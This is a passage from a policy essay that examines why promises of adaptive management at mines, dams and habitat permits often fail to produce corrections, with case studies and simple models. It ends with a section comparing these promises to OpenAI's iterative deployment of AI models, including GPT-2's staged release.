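The fourth condition has no counterpart in Fischman and Ruhl's list of shortcuts, and it may matter most for mines and dams. A salmon farmer who pollutes an inlet can use less feed, but Imperial could not test a full-sized pit lake at Kearl until the mining was over, when it would be too late to leave the bitumen in the ground. In *Regulating the Known Unknowns*, Hanson (2011) criticized officials in Queensland and New South Wales for relying on adaptive management for coal seam gas. Extracting the gas could damage groundwater irreversibly, and she considered the method unsuitable for such harm,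 an objection that a well-written plan would not overcome.

### A checklist for reading a plan

A reader can test a plan by working out, for each threshold, the least the operator could do after crossing it and still comply. Under the smelt scheme, that minimum was little more than a meeting. Words such as "consider", "target" and "as appropriate" often weaken an obligation.

| Look for | If it is missing |
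|---|---|
| A measurable objective with a date | Nobody can show that the project has failed. |
| Baseline data from before the project | The operator can blame later damage on something else. |
| A monitoring method that specifies what to measure, where and how often | The agency approved the project without knowing whether anyone would detect the harm. |
| A threshold that leaves time to act | Officials may argue over whether a result is bad until it is too late to fix. |
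| A required action with a deadline | Crossing the threshold may lead only to a discussion. |
| Evidence that the action works | The operator could carry out the whole plan and the harm could continue. |
| A rule on who may change the threshold, and how | The operator or agency may relax the limit when it becomes inconvenient. |

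## What happened after approval at mines and dams

A plan that passes every check on paper may still change nothing once the mine is running. Researchers can find out only by obtaining the reports that companies file years after approval, and few have done this for more than one project at a time.

### Thirteen energy projects in Alberta

Olszynski came closest to a direct test. He studied thirteen projects, of which two were coal mines, three were oil sands mines and eight were in situ operations, which extract bitumen through wells instead of digging it up. For each project, the company had proposed adaptive management for at least one environmental problem. Some of the impact statements, permits and follow-up reports were public, and he obtained others through freedom of information requests or from the regulator.

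In their proposals, most companies described adaptive management as a routine strategy that guaranteed effective mitigation, although the method is designed for cases where nobody knows what will work. Almost all of the six steps in the cycle were missing or incomplete, and the companies had given little or no thought to experimental design. The permits then often required adaptive management for far fewer problems than the companies had proposed it for, with the one exception of Suncor's Fort Hills oil sands mine. Where a permit did require it, the wording was generally vague and seemed unenforceable.

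In the follow-up reports, Olszynski found either no adaptive management or something barely distinguishable from ordinary compliance monitoring, such as checking whether noise levels met the standard. A company can learn from that check whether it is obeying its permit, but not whether another way of reducing the noise would work better. Olszynski titled the full paper *Failed Experiments*, and none of the thirteen projects had produced much learning.

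The study covers one province and relies on documents, so it would miss changes that a company made but did not report. The documents also limited how well Olszynski could judge effectiveness. His results are good evidence that the promised procedure mostly did not take place, but they do not show how much damage followed. It is too early to judge some of the promises. Oil sands companies have invoked adaptive management for end pit lakes like those planned at Kearl, and Olszynski expects there to be about thirty such lakes by the middle of the century.

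In *Adaptive Management in Policy and Regulatory Regimes*, Maksimovic (2023) asked whether the law would let anyone keep such promises. She collected 62 government policies on water and wastewater from shale gas development in Alberta and British Columbia, and found that more than half supported or recommended adaptive management. She then reviewed 7,050 subsections of the legislation and regulations beneath those policies, and concluded that managers probably could not implement adaptive management effectively under those rules. She studied the rules and not what happened at gas wells, but her conclusion suggests that some of the companies in Olszynski's sample might have struggled even if they had tried harder.

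### Surveys of other programmes

The record outside the energy industry is not much better. Walters, one of the method's main developers, looked back on it in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). He knew of more than 100 attempts, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. He counted most as failures because nobody ever carried out the experimental programme, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. But his standard required large, deliberate experiments, so a project whose managers monitored carefully and corrected mistakes without running one could still count as a failure.

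In *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles, only 61 of which claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 described 54 separate projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data that an outsider could check. Some managers adjust well without writing a paper about it, so the true number of working programmes is probably higher.

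Mine permits depend on predictions about water quality. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the impact statements for 71 American mines that produce metals such as gold and copper, and studied 25 of them in detail. The impact statements had predicted that the mines would comply with water quality standards. At 19 of the 25 (76%), mining later pushed pollution in streams or groundwater above those standards. At 16 of them, mitigation failed to prevent the contamination.

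The researchers needed mines with usable data, so the 25 mines were not a random sample and the 76% is not an estimate for all American mines. Earthworks, which published the study, also campaigns against mining pollution. The result is still poor for mitigation that companies had designed and described in advance, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from remedies that nobody has designed yet.

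### The Muskrat Falls dam

The Muskrat Falls hydroelectric dam shows how a correction can fail to come. Nalcor Energy, the provincial energy company, built it on the Churchill River in Labrador. When a new reservoir floods land, bacteria in the soil convert mercury into methylmercury, a more toxic form that accumulates in the fish and seals that Indigenous people downstream eat. One model predicted ten times as much methylmercury in the river below the dam and 2.6 times as much in the surface water of Lake Melville, which the river flows into.

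By October 2016, protesters had occupied the site and three people were on hunger strike. Premier Dwight Ball met the leaders of three Indigenous governments and organizations and agreed to set up an independent committee of experts. He said he "imagined" the government would accept recommendations supported by science.

On 10 April 2018, the Independent Expert Advisory Committee made its main recommendation, that Nalcor remove the soil from 1,031 hectares and cap another 39.5 hectares of wetland with sand or clay before flooding the reservoir in July 2019. All four voting members supported the capping, and three also supported the soil removal. The non-voting representatives of the province and Nalcor opposed both. Nalcor's engineering consultant considered the work feasible in time if it began in August or September 2018, but nobody could be sure how well the measures would work. *Mitigation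 of Methylmercury in the Muskrat Falls Reservoir* reports that the committee's experts could not find any reservoir in the world where anyone had acted to control methylmercury.

What followed is unusually well documented, because the province's legislature asked the Office of the Auditor General of Newfoundland and Labrador to investigate. Its report, *Physical Mitigation of Muskrat Falls Reservoir Wetlands*, gives the dates:

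- **25 July 2018.** Nalcor asked the environment department for permission to cap 28 hectares, about 70% of the recommended area. It already had a contractor nearby building fish habitat, so it expected to pay only $5 to $6 million.
- **August 2018.** Nalcor's representative wrote to the department three times and warned that the window for the work was closing. On 29 August the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, kept the request on hold so as not to appear to decide for the Cabinet. The deputy minister also met the Premier that day to discuss methylmercury monitoring, and did not raise the request.
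- **1 November 2018.** The contractor finished the fish habitat, closed the camp and left.
- **9 January 2019.** The Cabinet approved the capping but not the soil removal.
- **14 January 2019.** The deputy minister told Nalcor to go ahead. Nalcor answered that it was too late.

The auditor general found no evidence that the government had missed the deadline intentionally, but also no plausible reason for the delay. Officials may have been less anxious because they believed Nalcor could cap the wetlands after the flooding, although the consultant had warned that this would be dangerous for the workers. The department also had no procedure for tracking how long a request had been on hold.

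In July 2019 the province offered each of the three Indigenous governments and organizations $10 million in place of the work. The Innu Nation and the NunatuKavut Community Council accepted. The Nunatsiavut Government refused because it believed the province had missed the deadline on purpose, as APTN News reported in *Muskrat Falls*.

How much the missed deadline mattered is less clear. A later deputy minister told the auditors that capping the wetlands would have cut methylmercury by only about 2%, and that measurements since the flooding suggested an even smaller benefit, too small to detect. The committee's chair considered the 2% misleading. The model behind it used only the wetlands' area, about 2% of the reservoir, and left out the amount of carbon beneath them. At other reservoirs peat had floated up into the water, and if that happened at Muskrat Falls, capping could have cut methylmercury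 by much more.

The measurements available to the auditors were too early to settle the argument. The auditors finished gathering evidence in November 2021, little more than two years after the planned flooding. The committee had expected methylmercury to peak in the water one to five years after flooding and in fish somewhat later, with fish taking decades to recover. The early results were encouraging but did not rule out a later rise.

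Under the same model, removing the soil would cut methylmercury by 20 to 25%, although one expert feared that doing it badly could cancel out the benefit. If the model was roughly right, the Cabinet's decision not to remove the soil mattered much more than the missed deadline for capping. Nalcor, the operator, had opposed the work but then tried to get permission to do part of it, which counts against assuming that the operator is always the obstacle.

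### The Carmichael coal mine

Governments approved the Carmichael mine in Queensland while experts still disagreed about where the water in the Doongmabulla Springs came from. Adani, an Indian conglomerate, proposed the mine in 2010. The springs, about 8 kilometres west of it, feed some 160 wetlands in dry cattle country and are sacred to the Wangan and Jagalingou people. The mine has to pump out groundwater to keep its pits dry, which could reduce the flow to the springs if they are connected to that groundwater.

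In Queensland's Land Court in 2015, Adani argued that the springs drew on a shallow layer of sandstone, separated from the coal by shale that lets little water through. Experts for the mine's opponents thought the water might rise from deeper rock along a fault. Currell, Werner and colleagues (2017), in *Problems with the application of hydrogeological science to regulation of Australian mining*, found that the available data fitted the fault explanation too. Surveys at the mine had found at least one fault that seemed to cut through the shale, but they stopped at the edge of the mining lease, so they could not show whether any fault ran near the springs. Adani's own tests of how easily water moves through the shale gave results that differed by a factor of about 3,000. Two of the paper's five authors had given evidence for the opponents, but the federal government took the gaps they describe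 seriously enough to require Adani to submit research plans on them before it started digging.

The federal government approved the mine in October 2015, and Queensland issued its environmental permit in February 2016. The conditions allow mining to lower the water level at the Doongmabulla Springs by no more than 20 centimetres. Experts on both sides agreed that a smaller group nearby, the Mellaluka Springs, would dry up. The governments accepted that loss, but at Doongmabulla they relied on further research and adjustment.

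By 2020 both governments had approved Adani's plan for the springs. Groundwater researchers, including Currell, objected that the company had made little effort to work out what it would do if monitoring showed that the springs needed protection. In a statement that RMIT University published with the criticism, Adani replied that the approvals contained more than 270 environmental conditions, over 100 of them on groundwater, and that the plan had been through almost two years of scientific review. The number of conditions does not show how Adani would respond to bad monitoring results, which was the researchers' concern.

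Adani reached coal in June 2021, according to Environmental Law Australia's chronology. That October, Flinders University's *Fresh concerns for wetlands* (2021) quoted the researcher who led the most rigorous study of the springs so far as saying that his team still "cannot definitively identify the source of water".

Part of the adaptive management then worked as intended. The permit required Adani's Australian company, now called Bravus, to rerun its groundwater model with new data. The first rerun predicted that open-cut mining would not harm the springs, but that underground mining, planned for the 2030s, would lower the groundwater by more than the permit allowed. In March 2023 the state ordered Bravus not to start underground mining until officials had approved a second rerun (Queensland Department of Environment and Science, *Review of groundwater modelling at Carmichael coal mine*,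 2023). The company and the regulator had found the problem about ten years before underground mining was due to begin, and the regulator had the power to stop it.

Bravus challenged the order in court. It argued in *Bravus takes Queensland Government to court for regulatory failure* (2024) that it had caused no harm and broken no rule. It also said it had already promised publicly not to mine underground until it had done the extra work, but the regulator evidently did not consider that promise enough.

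The state also asked two national science agencies to check the model. CSIRO and Geoscience Australia (2023), in *Bravus (Carmichael)*, reported little confidence in its predictions and found that the modelling report did not meet the permit's requirements. For example, the model had the Carmichael River gaining water from the ground when it should have been losing water.

They were also worried about the thresholds for groundwater at the monitoring wells. Bravus calculated each one as follows:

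threshold = average level before mining − (*A* × largest predicted fall + ½ × natural range)

*A*, the percentage applied to the predicted fall in water level, was between 50% and 100%, depending on the type of well. A worse prediction therefore produces a looser threshold, which can show that the model was wrong but does not limit the harm. The 2013 model had predicted that water in certain wells near the Mellaluka Springs would fall by less than 1 metre, whereas the rerun predicted 60 to 80 metres. The reviewers doubted whether the new figures were realistic. But the company's rules set *A* at 90% where the predicted fall was more than 10 metres, so with a predicted fall of 60 metres, the water could drop 54 metres without crossing the threshold.

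Open-cut mining continued throughout. In November 2023 a group of Wangan and Jagalingou custodians asked the department to stop it until scientists could be sure that the springs were safe. The department refused in a letter that the Supreme Court of Queensland later quoted in *Nagana Yarrbayn Wangan and Jagalingou Cultural Custodians Ltd v Chief Executive* (2025). The department wrote that Bravus's modelling had not shown open-cut mining going over the permitted limits, but also that it had declined to approve the report on that modelling. If the model was too unreliable to approve, it was weak evidence that the springs were safe. According to an article by groundwater researchers in The Conversation, department staff testified in 2024, in Bravus's case against the order, that the risk to the springs was increasing while mining continued.

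The Supreme Court held in June 2025 that the refusal was not the kind of decision it could review, though it let the custodians seek a declaration that the department had acted unlawfully. In January 2026 the Court of Appeal took a broader view and found it arguable that the refusal had affected their cultural rights, according to the Queensland Human Rights Commission's *DESI v Nagana Yarrbayn Wangan and Jagalingou Cultural Custodians Ltd* (2026). The state let the deadline for a further appeal pass, and by March the case was heading for trial, according to Guenzler's *Doongmabulla Springs case heads to trial after State declines to appeal* (2026). Bravus, which is not a party, called the case "lawfare" in its *Media statement on Nagana Yarrbayn Wangan and Jagalingou Cultural Custodians* (2025) and said that neither its current nor its future mining put the springs at risk.

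Nobody has shown that the mine has damaged the Doongmabulla Springs, and Bravus may be right. But groundwater can take decades to respond to mining, and the company had only two years of pre-mine measurements to compare later changes against. Scientists were still doing basic work ten years after the state issued the permit, when Gibson, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Using a novel chain of models to mimic source aquifer depressurisation impacts*, described a method for predicting how individual wetlands would respond to a fall in water pressure.

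### The Elk Valley coal mines

The promises in the Elk Valley of British Columbia were much firmer, and the regulator enforced some of them. The mining company Teck ran five coal mines there. Rain and melting snow wash selenium from the waste rock into the rivers, where it can deform fish and stop them reproducing. In 2013 the province ordered Teck to write a water quality plan for the whole valley. It approved the plan in November 2014 and issued a permit that limited selenium, set deadlines for building treatment plants and required an adaptive management plan.

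Teck's first large treatment plant, at West Line Creek, killed fish within months of starting up. The company pleaded guilty and in 2017 had to pay $1.4 million. It also discovered that the plant removed most of the selenium but converted some of the rest into forms that living things absorb more easily. Measurements of total selenium alone would have suggested that the plant was working well. Teck added another treatment step in 2018, so in this case the company did learn from monitoring and change its equipment.

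But Teck missed the deadline at the end of 2018 for its next plant, on the Fording River. In early 2023 the province imposed penalties of about $16 million for the late plant and for exceeding pollution limits. Teck had already received a federal penalty of $60 million in 2021, the highest ever under Canada's Fisheries Act, but that was for pollution in 2012, before the plan existed, so it is not evidence that the plan failed.

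*Growth of Coal Mining Operations in the Elk River Valley* (Storb and colleagues, 2023) found that the concentration of selenium in the Elk River, adjusted for changes in river flow, rose by 581% between 1984 and 2022. In the Kootenay River, which flows into the same reservoir, it fell by 10%. The comparison strongly suggests that the mines caused the increase. Most of those years came before the 2014 plan, so the increase does not measure how well the plan worked. Teck reported that its plants removed at least 95% of the selenium from the water they treated, but they did not treat all of the water that ran off the waste rock.

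Elk Valley had most of what the Alberta projects lacked, including numerical limits, deadlines and a regulator willing to impose penalties. These got treatment plants built, but years after mining had filled the valleys with waste rock that will keep releasing selenium for a very long time.

### A programme that does adjust

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often promises to adjust fail. Muskrat Falls, Carmichael and Elk Valley have long public records because people fought over them, whereas an operator who found and fixed a leak in a mine's second year would attract little attention. Nobody can tell what would have happened without the promise, either. An agency might have refused the permit or granted it with less monitoring.

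Adaptive management can work, and the usual example is American duck hunting. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set mallard hunting rules this way since 1995. It started with four models, which differed on whether ducks killed by hunters would mostly have died anyway and on how much crowding reduces breeding. The Service gave the models equal weight at first, but yearly counts have increasingly supported the ones in which crowding has little effect.

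The Service also fixes its response in advance. It publishes a table that gives the best hunting season for each combination of duck numbers and ponds on the Canadian prairies, so a bad count leads to a particular set of rules rather than just a discussion.

The table's recommended season for mid-continent mallards has been the most generous one year after year since the late 1990s, so hunters there have seldom noticed any adjustment. Eastern mallards are a better test, because their numbers fell. In 2019 the Service cut the daily limit along the Atlantic coast from four mallards to two, although hunters disliked it. It restored the limit of four in 2023, after a new assessment showed that the population could support it.

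## Why the promised correction often does not come

A public agency counts mallards, and hunters lose only some ducks in a bad year. At a mine, the company may do the monitoring, the damage may take decades to appear, and the correction may mean giving up the income from a pit it has already dug. American law professors Eric Biber, Alejandro Camacho and Holly Doremus have studied why such arrangements fail. Many of the causes they describe would apply even if everyone involved had meant to keep the promise.

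### The operator pays for and runs the monitoring

The US Endangered Species Act forbids killing or harming endangered animals, and harm can include destroying their habitat. Since 1982, landowners and developers have been able to get a permit to do some of this harm by submitting a habitat conservation plan, which sets out how they will limit the damage or make up for it. *Making Regulation Evolve*, a 2006 working paper by Camacho, found that the two federal wildlife agencies in charge checked whether permit holders obeyed their plans, but left it mainly to the permit holders to find out how the species were faring and whether the protective measures worked. Permit holders therefore had a reason not to look very hard for problems, since they might have to pay for the corrections.

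The most thorough study available to Camacho, by the ecologist Peter Kareiva and colleagues, examined 43 plans in 1999. Only 22 had a clear programme for monitoring the effects, and only 7 had one good enough to show whether the plan was succeeding. The agencies could not do the missing monitoring themselves. Federal auditors found that agency field staff spent about 2% of their time on monitoring. One official in Washington State oversaw eleven plans covering nearly 2.2 million acres, along with other duties. The head of the programme at the Fish and Wildlife Service admitted that once staff approved a permit, they tended to move on to the next one.

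Hiring outsiders does not solve the problem if the operator still controls the money. In Alberta, oil sands companies paid regional organizations for much of the monitoring their permits required. The Auditor General of Alberta's *Joint Canada–Alberta Plan for Oil Sands Monitoring* (2014) found that this left the environment department with little control over how those organizations did the work or reported the results. From 2014, the province collected the money from the companies and paid directly for the monitoring in the joint plan.

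### Monitoring budgets lapse

Monitoring is easy to cut because the loss takes years to show. Biber (2011), in *The Problem of Environmental Monitoring*, points out that nobody holds a rally in Washington to demand more of it. When the American earth observation satellites ran over budget, Congress and the agencies cut the climate measurements first and protected the weather forecasts. Biber cites one specialist's estimate, based on personal experience rather than a count, that 80 to 90% of monitoring programmes fail or end early for lack of resources. The estimate fits Biber's argument that monitoring has few defenders. If the results start to matter, monitoring gains opponents, because somebody may lose money when the data come in.

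In 2012 Alberta and the federal government agreed on a joint programme to monitor the oil sands, with companies contributing up to C$50 million a year. The first annual report still came out 15 months after the end of the year it covered. It listed one wildlife project as complete, although staff had assessed only two of the three species because they lacked the money for the third.

In 2014 a new agency, the Alberta Environmental Monitoring, Evaluation and Reporting Agency, took over the province's share of the monitoring. The government wanted to make the results more credible by separating monitoring from regulation. Two years later it closed the agency. *Environmental black-eye in Alberta* (Park, 2016) reports that the funding agreement expired in 2015 and nobody renewed it, partly because the agency would not accept the federal environment department as an equal partner. Paul Boothe,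 who reviewed the agency for the province, called it a "failed experiment" and criticized its high costs. According to The Narwhal, the minister said that taking the monitoring back would make the government directly accountable for it.

The monitoring itself continued. An expert panel found good scientific progress since 2012, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Release of the Joint Canada–Alberta Oil Sands Monitoring* (2016). The Auditor General of Alberta (2018) found that the province's environment department managed projects better after it took over again, but that the annual report was still late and incomplete.

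Biber considers separate monitoring agencies the most promising remedy, because an agency whose main job is to sell timber or approve mines has reasons not to look for damage. Alberta tried something similar and gave up within two years. Boothe concluded that the public had distrusted the earlier monitoring because it was bad, not because the government did it. If he was right, Alberta should have improved the monitoring before trying to make it independent.

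### The harm shows late

In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011), Doremus argues that adaptive management makes sense only if managers lack information that matters to their decision, can get it in time to use it, and can still change course. Managers nearly always lack some important information, so the first condition rules out very little, but getting that information in time is much harder.

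The effects of pumping groundwater often appear too slowly for monitoring to catch them in time. The US Geological Survey simulated a century of steady pumping from an aquifer that feeds the Snake River in Idaho. For one well site, the river's losses reached half of the amount pumped after 23 years and about 90% after 100 years. A regulator who checked the river in the tenth year would have seen well under the full effect, and the river would have kept losing water for some time even if pumping had stopped that day. In *Australia's 'learning by doing' approach to managing large mines*, Currell and Werner (2024) conclude from cases like the Carmichael mine that governments should limit a mine's location, size and pumping from the start when the delay is long and the damage may be permanent.

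A decline in wildlife can also take a long time to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Biber cites a study of seabird monitoring that put the wait at 11 to 69 years. Managers commonly assume that a population is stable unless the data show a statistically significant fall, so a weak survey tends to make a population look stable. When Congress asked the federal fisheries agency whether a method of catching tuna was harming dolphins, the agency calculated that it needed to examine at least 300 dolphins of each species, but it examined 56 in total.

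Doremus notes that a lesson learned too late for one project may still help with the next. An agency cannot dig out a stream after a coal company has buried it in mining waste, but it will receive other applications to bury streams. This works only if somebody collects the results. When Camacho looked at the habitat plans, there were more than 450, and the agencies still had no central database of the plans or their biological data. *Can Regulation Evolve?* (2007), the published version of his study, praises a few of the plans but concludes that the agencies never seriously treated the programme as the experiment it was supposed to be.

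### The money is already spent

Building a project changes the sensible response to its harm. Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and will then earn $1.2 billion over its life, after running costs, but will do damage that the public values at $400 million. A regulator who knew this beforehand should refuse the permit, because the damage is larger than the mine's net gain of $200 million.

Now suppose the regulator learns of the damage just after the mine opens. The $1 billion is already spent, and closing the mine won't recover it. Closing would prevent $400 million of damage but give up $1.2 billion of earnings, so a regulator weighing costs and benefits as before should let the mine run. The same reversal happens for any damage between $200 million and $1.2 billion. Workers and towns that now depend on the mine add to the pressure to keep it open. A regulator can therefore sincerely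 promise to close the mine if the harm turns out to be serious, and then have good reasons not to.

The operator makes a narrower calculation. It will stop, or make any other expensive correction, only if continuing costs it more than stopping. If the only cost of continuing is a possible penalty, the condition is:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > cost of the correction

Suppose the promised correction is to close the mine for six months, which would cost the company $60 million. If it keeps mining, it faces a 60% chance of a $5 million fine, an expected cost of $3 million. Breaking the promise therefore saves the company $57 million on average. The fine would have to be more than $100 million for closing to be cheaper. But if the correction were a $2 million repair, the $5 million fine would be enough, so a company's record of prompt small repairs is weak evidence that it would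 accept a long shutdown.

Companies also worry about their reputation and next permit, and some managers will keep a promise even at a loss. A bond lodged before construction can give a company a financial reason to keep its promise.

People who benefit from a finished project may also try to stop the monitoring. Biber describes the Fish Passage Center, a small agency that tracked salmon in the Pacific Northwest, where dams kill many young fish. One of its staff wrote a memo supporting court-ordered changes to how the dams were operated. A senator from Idaho, where industry benefited from the dams, called this political advocacy and tried to abolish the agency through a spending bill. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency could continue.

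Threatening to revoke a permit achieves little if the holder already has what it wanted. Under many habitat plans the developer does most of the harm early, and Camacho found that in some plans revocation was the only remedy the agencies had kept. He found no record of the Fish and Wildlife Service ever revoking one of these permits. Many holders may have complied, but in a case about sea turtles in Florida, a court let the Service leave a county's permit in place despite evidence of repeated violations.

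### Permit holders are protected from later demands

Sometimes the regulator has promised not to ask for more. Landowners were reluctant to apply for habitat permits if the government could keep adding conditions, so the wildlife agencies adopted the "No Surprises" rule. Under this rule, the government must pay for any extra protection needed because of unforeseen events. Even for foreseeable events, the permit holder has to do more only if the plan lists them and new data show a need.

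Suppose a plan lists drought but not disease, and disease then kills half of the animals. The holder has still complied with the plan and doesn't have to do anything more. Since the applicant largely writes the plan, it has a strong reason to keep the list short. It also has a reason to avoid research, which might reveal a problem that the plan does oblige it to fix.

The 1999 study suggests that applicants responded accordingly. Only 15 of the 43 plans had any mechanism for changing course as new information came in. Adaptive management also came up less often when the data were inadequate, and the need for it greatest, than when they were adequate (45% of cases versus 77%).

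Ruhl, who later studied the court cases with Fischman, regarded the rule as a way of dividing risk between landowners and the public, which is a reasonable defence of it. The government can still adjust a plan if it pays for the changes, but federal auditors reported in 2002 that the agencies had about $2 million a year for monitoring and implementing all the plans. Across 450 plans, that is roughly $4,400 a year each, too little to buy much habitat.

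### Committees that advise but cannot decide

Glen Canyon Dam stands on the Colorado River just upstream of the Grand Canyon. The timing and size of its water releases affect electricity production, endangered fish, trout fishing and the sandbars where rafters camp. In 1997 the Department of the Interior set up an adaptive management programme to help it balance these interests, with a work group that represents them.

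The work group is a federal advisory committee (Bureau of Reclamation, *Public Meeting of the Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group*, 2026), so it cannot change how the dam operates. Under a draft motion that the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) circulated for the group's August meeting, members would only have "recommended" the next year's budgets to the Secretary of the Interior. The budgets were meant to keep the most important monitoring going if funding was cut.

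The programme has taught scientists much about which policies help the river. But in *Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon* (2010), Susskind, Camacho and Schenk judged that it had failed to produce useful recommendations with broad support, despite good intentions and considerable resources. They mainly blamed how Congress and the Interior Department had designed it. In *A critical assessment of collaborative adaptive management in practice* (2012), they called for clear overarching goals. Without them, a study can show that a certain release pattern would help the fish but reduce electricity generation, and the members will still disagree about whether to adopt it.

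Biber reports that water and power interests repeatedly asked for more monitoring at Glen Canyon Dam, which observers took as a way to avoid major changes meant to protect endangered species. He adds that poor monitoring may be the most effective way to delay, because it never settles the question. Some of the delay also came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which, Doremus notes, was reluctant to allow experimental floods from the dam because they might harm the Kanab ambersnail, a protected species.

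The Secretary can act without the committee's agreement. But waiting looks responsible while the committee is still deliberating, and members who prefer the present arrangement lose nothing by the delay.

### How the causes multiply

A simple model shows how these obstacles combine. It extends the earlier calculation for the end pit lakes by treating time as a separate step:

share of harm removed = *D* × *T* × *A* × *R*

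*D* is the chance that monitoring detects the harm. *T* is the chance that a detected harm is found in time, *A* is the chance that somebody then acts, and *R* is the share of the harm that the action can undo. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Situation | *D* | *T* | *A* | *R* | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | about 10% |
| Stronger enforcement | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 22% |
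| Earlier warning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | about 17% |
| Stronger enforcement and earlier warning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 39% |
| Stronger enforcement, but the operator looks less hard | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 11% |

The promise removes only a tenth of the harm, even though none of the starting numbers looks terrible. Stronger enforcement would help, but even if somebody acted every time, the promise would remove only 24% of the harm, because enforcement alone cannot make up for a warning that comes too late.

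An operator that expects to pay for whatever it finds may search less carefully. The last row of the table shows that if tougher enforcement halves the chance of detection, nearly all of the gain disappears. A regulator who raises the penalties should therefore also have someone other than the operator do the monitoring.

### Bad faith or ordinary failure

Some critics suspect that companies and agencies never intend to adjust. Doremus assumes good faith in her analysis, but says she does not believe it is always, or even generally, present. She also warns that adaptive management can give agencies cover for putting off unpopular limits on business.

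Most of the failures described here probably had more ordinary causes than bad faith, although overwork is also easier to document than intent. The habitat agencies had too few staff, and Alberta's monitoring agency fell out with its federal partner. At Muskrat Falls, it was the government that let the deadline pass. The campaign against the Fish Passage Center was deliberate, but the senator had not promised to adjust anything.

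Mistakes and incentives are also hard to separate, because incentives affect which mistakes people correct. A company will call an official who forgets a request it badly wants approved, but it has no reason to remind an official who forgets to ask for a monitoring report that might lead to its mine being closed.

Comparing changes in both directions can help show whether corrections are missing only because an organization lacks staff, money or authority. An operator that quickly obtains looser limits when the data are good, but needs years of study before accepting tighter ones, can't blame a general shortage of staff. If the regulator supplies the missing money or authority, an organization that was merely overstretched should start making corrections. Internal records can be more direct evidence, for instance if they show that engineers told the company, before it made the promise, that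 the remedy would not work.

Much of this evidence appears only years after approval. But a company that seriously expects to make a correction should already have estimated its cost and set money aside, and a regulator can ask to see the budget before issuing the permit.

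## What AI developers promise when they release in order to learn

A mining company has to persuade a regulator before it digs, while an AI developer usually decides for itself when to release a model. The developer therefore makes its promise to learn and adjust mainly to users, governments and the public. OpenAI has written the most about its reasons for releasing models in order to learn, in documents that go back to 2019.

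### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

The fullest version of the argument is in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. OpenAI used to expect a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, developers could learn little from today's systems about the one that mattered, and could prepare for it only by treating each model as more dangerous than it looked. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each more useful than the last. The next system's problems should then resemble the present one's, and a developer can prepare for them by studying how people use its current model.

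OpenAI also argues that theory and laboratory experiments cannot predict every problem, because millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers would never think of. Walters made much the same argument about fish stocks, which he thought people could understand mainly by harvesting them.

The third argument for gradual release is that it gives the public time to adjust. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". A developer that worked in secret for years and then released something very powerful would have only one chance to get it right. On this view, holding a model back isn't automatically the safe choice, because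 AI keeps improving in the meantime and the public would first meet it in a stronger form. OpenAI therefore concluded in 2025 that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

The argument works best for harms that appear early and on a small scale, and that somebody can repair. If people start using a chatbot to write scam emails, the developer can notice, block some of those users and train the next model to refuse.

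### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI first tried releasing in steps with GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. The company announced it in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and said it was not sure this was the right decision. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

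OpenAI used the time between releases for research, much of it by outsiders. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

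In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the current version could change this. It did not say which findings, or how much misuse, would change the plan. In November OpenAI released it, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already available, scoring them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. But the version before that had scored 6.07. A developer that compares each model only with the last one can make a large change through steps that each look harmless.

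The GPT-2 release had monitoring, independent researchers and real pauses, which is more than most of the Alberta projects had. But it had no threshold and no required action, so nobody can say what result would have stopped it. It was also hard to reverse, because OpenAI could delay the next version but could not recall the ones it had already published for anyone to download.

### Five promises in one phrase

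"Iterative deployment" covers at least five promises, and OpenAI has made some of them much more precisely than others.

- To release in steps. OpenAI promises a series of models instead of one leap. In 2025 it added that it might limit a risky model to trusted users or a controlled setting, or release only tools that the AI had developed. It set no maximum size for a step and no minimum time between steps.
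- To monitor. OpenAI says that it monitors its models continuously after release, but its most exact figures concern training and testing inside the company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up worrying activity. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
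- To fix. OpenAI says that real-world use guides its research on the next generation of safeguards. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 essay gives a deadline for repairs or says which faults the company must fix before it releases another model.
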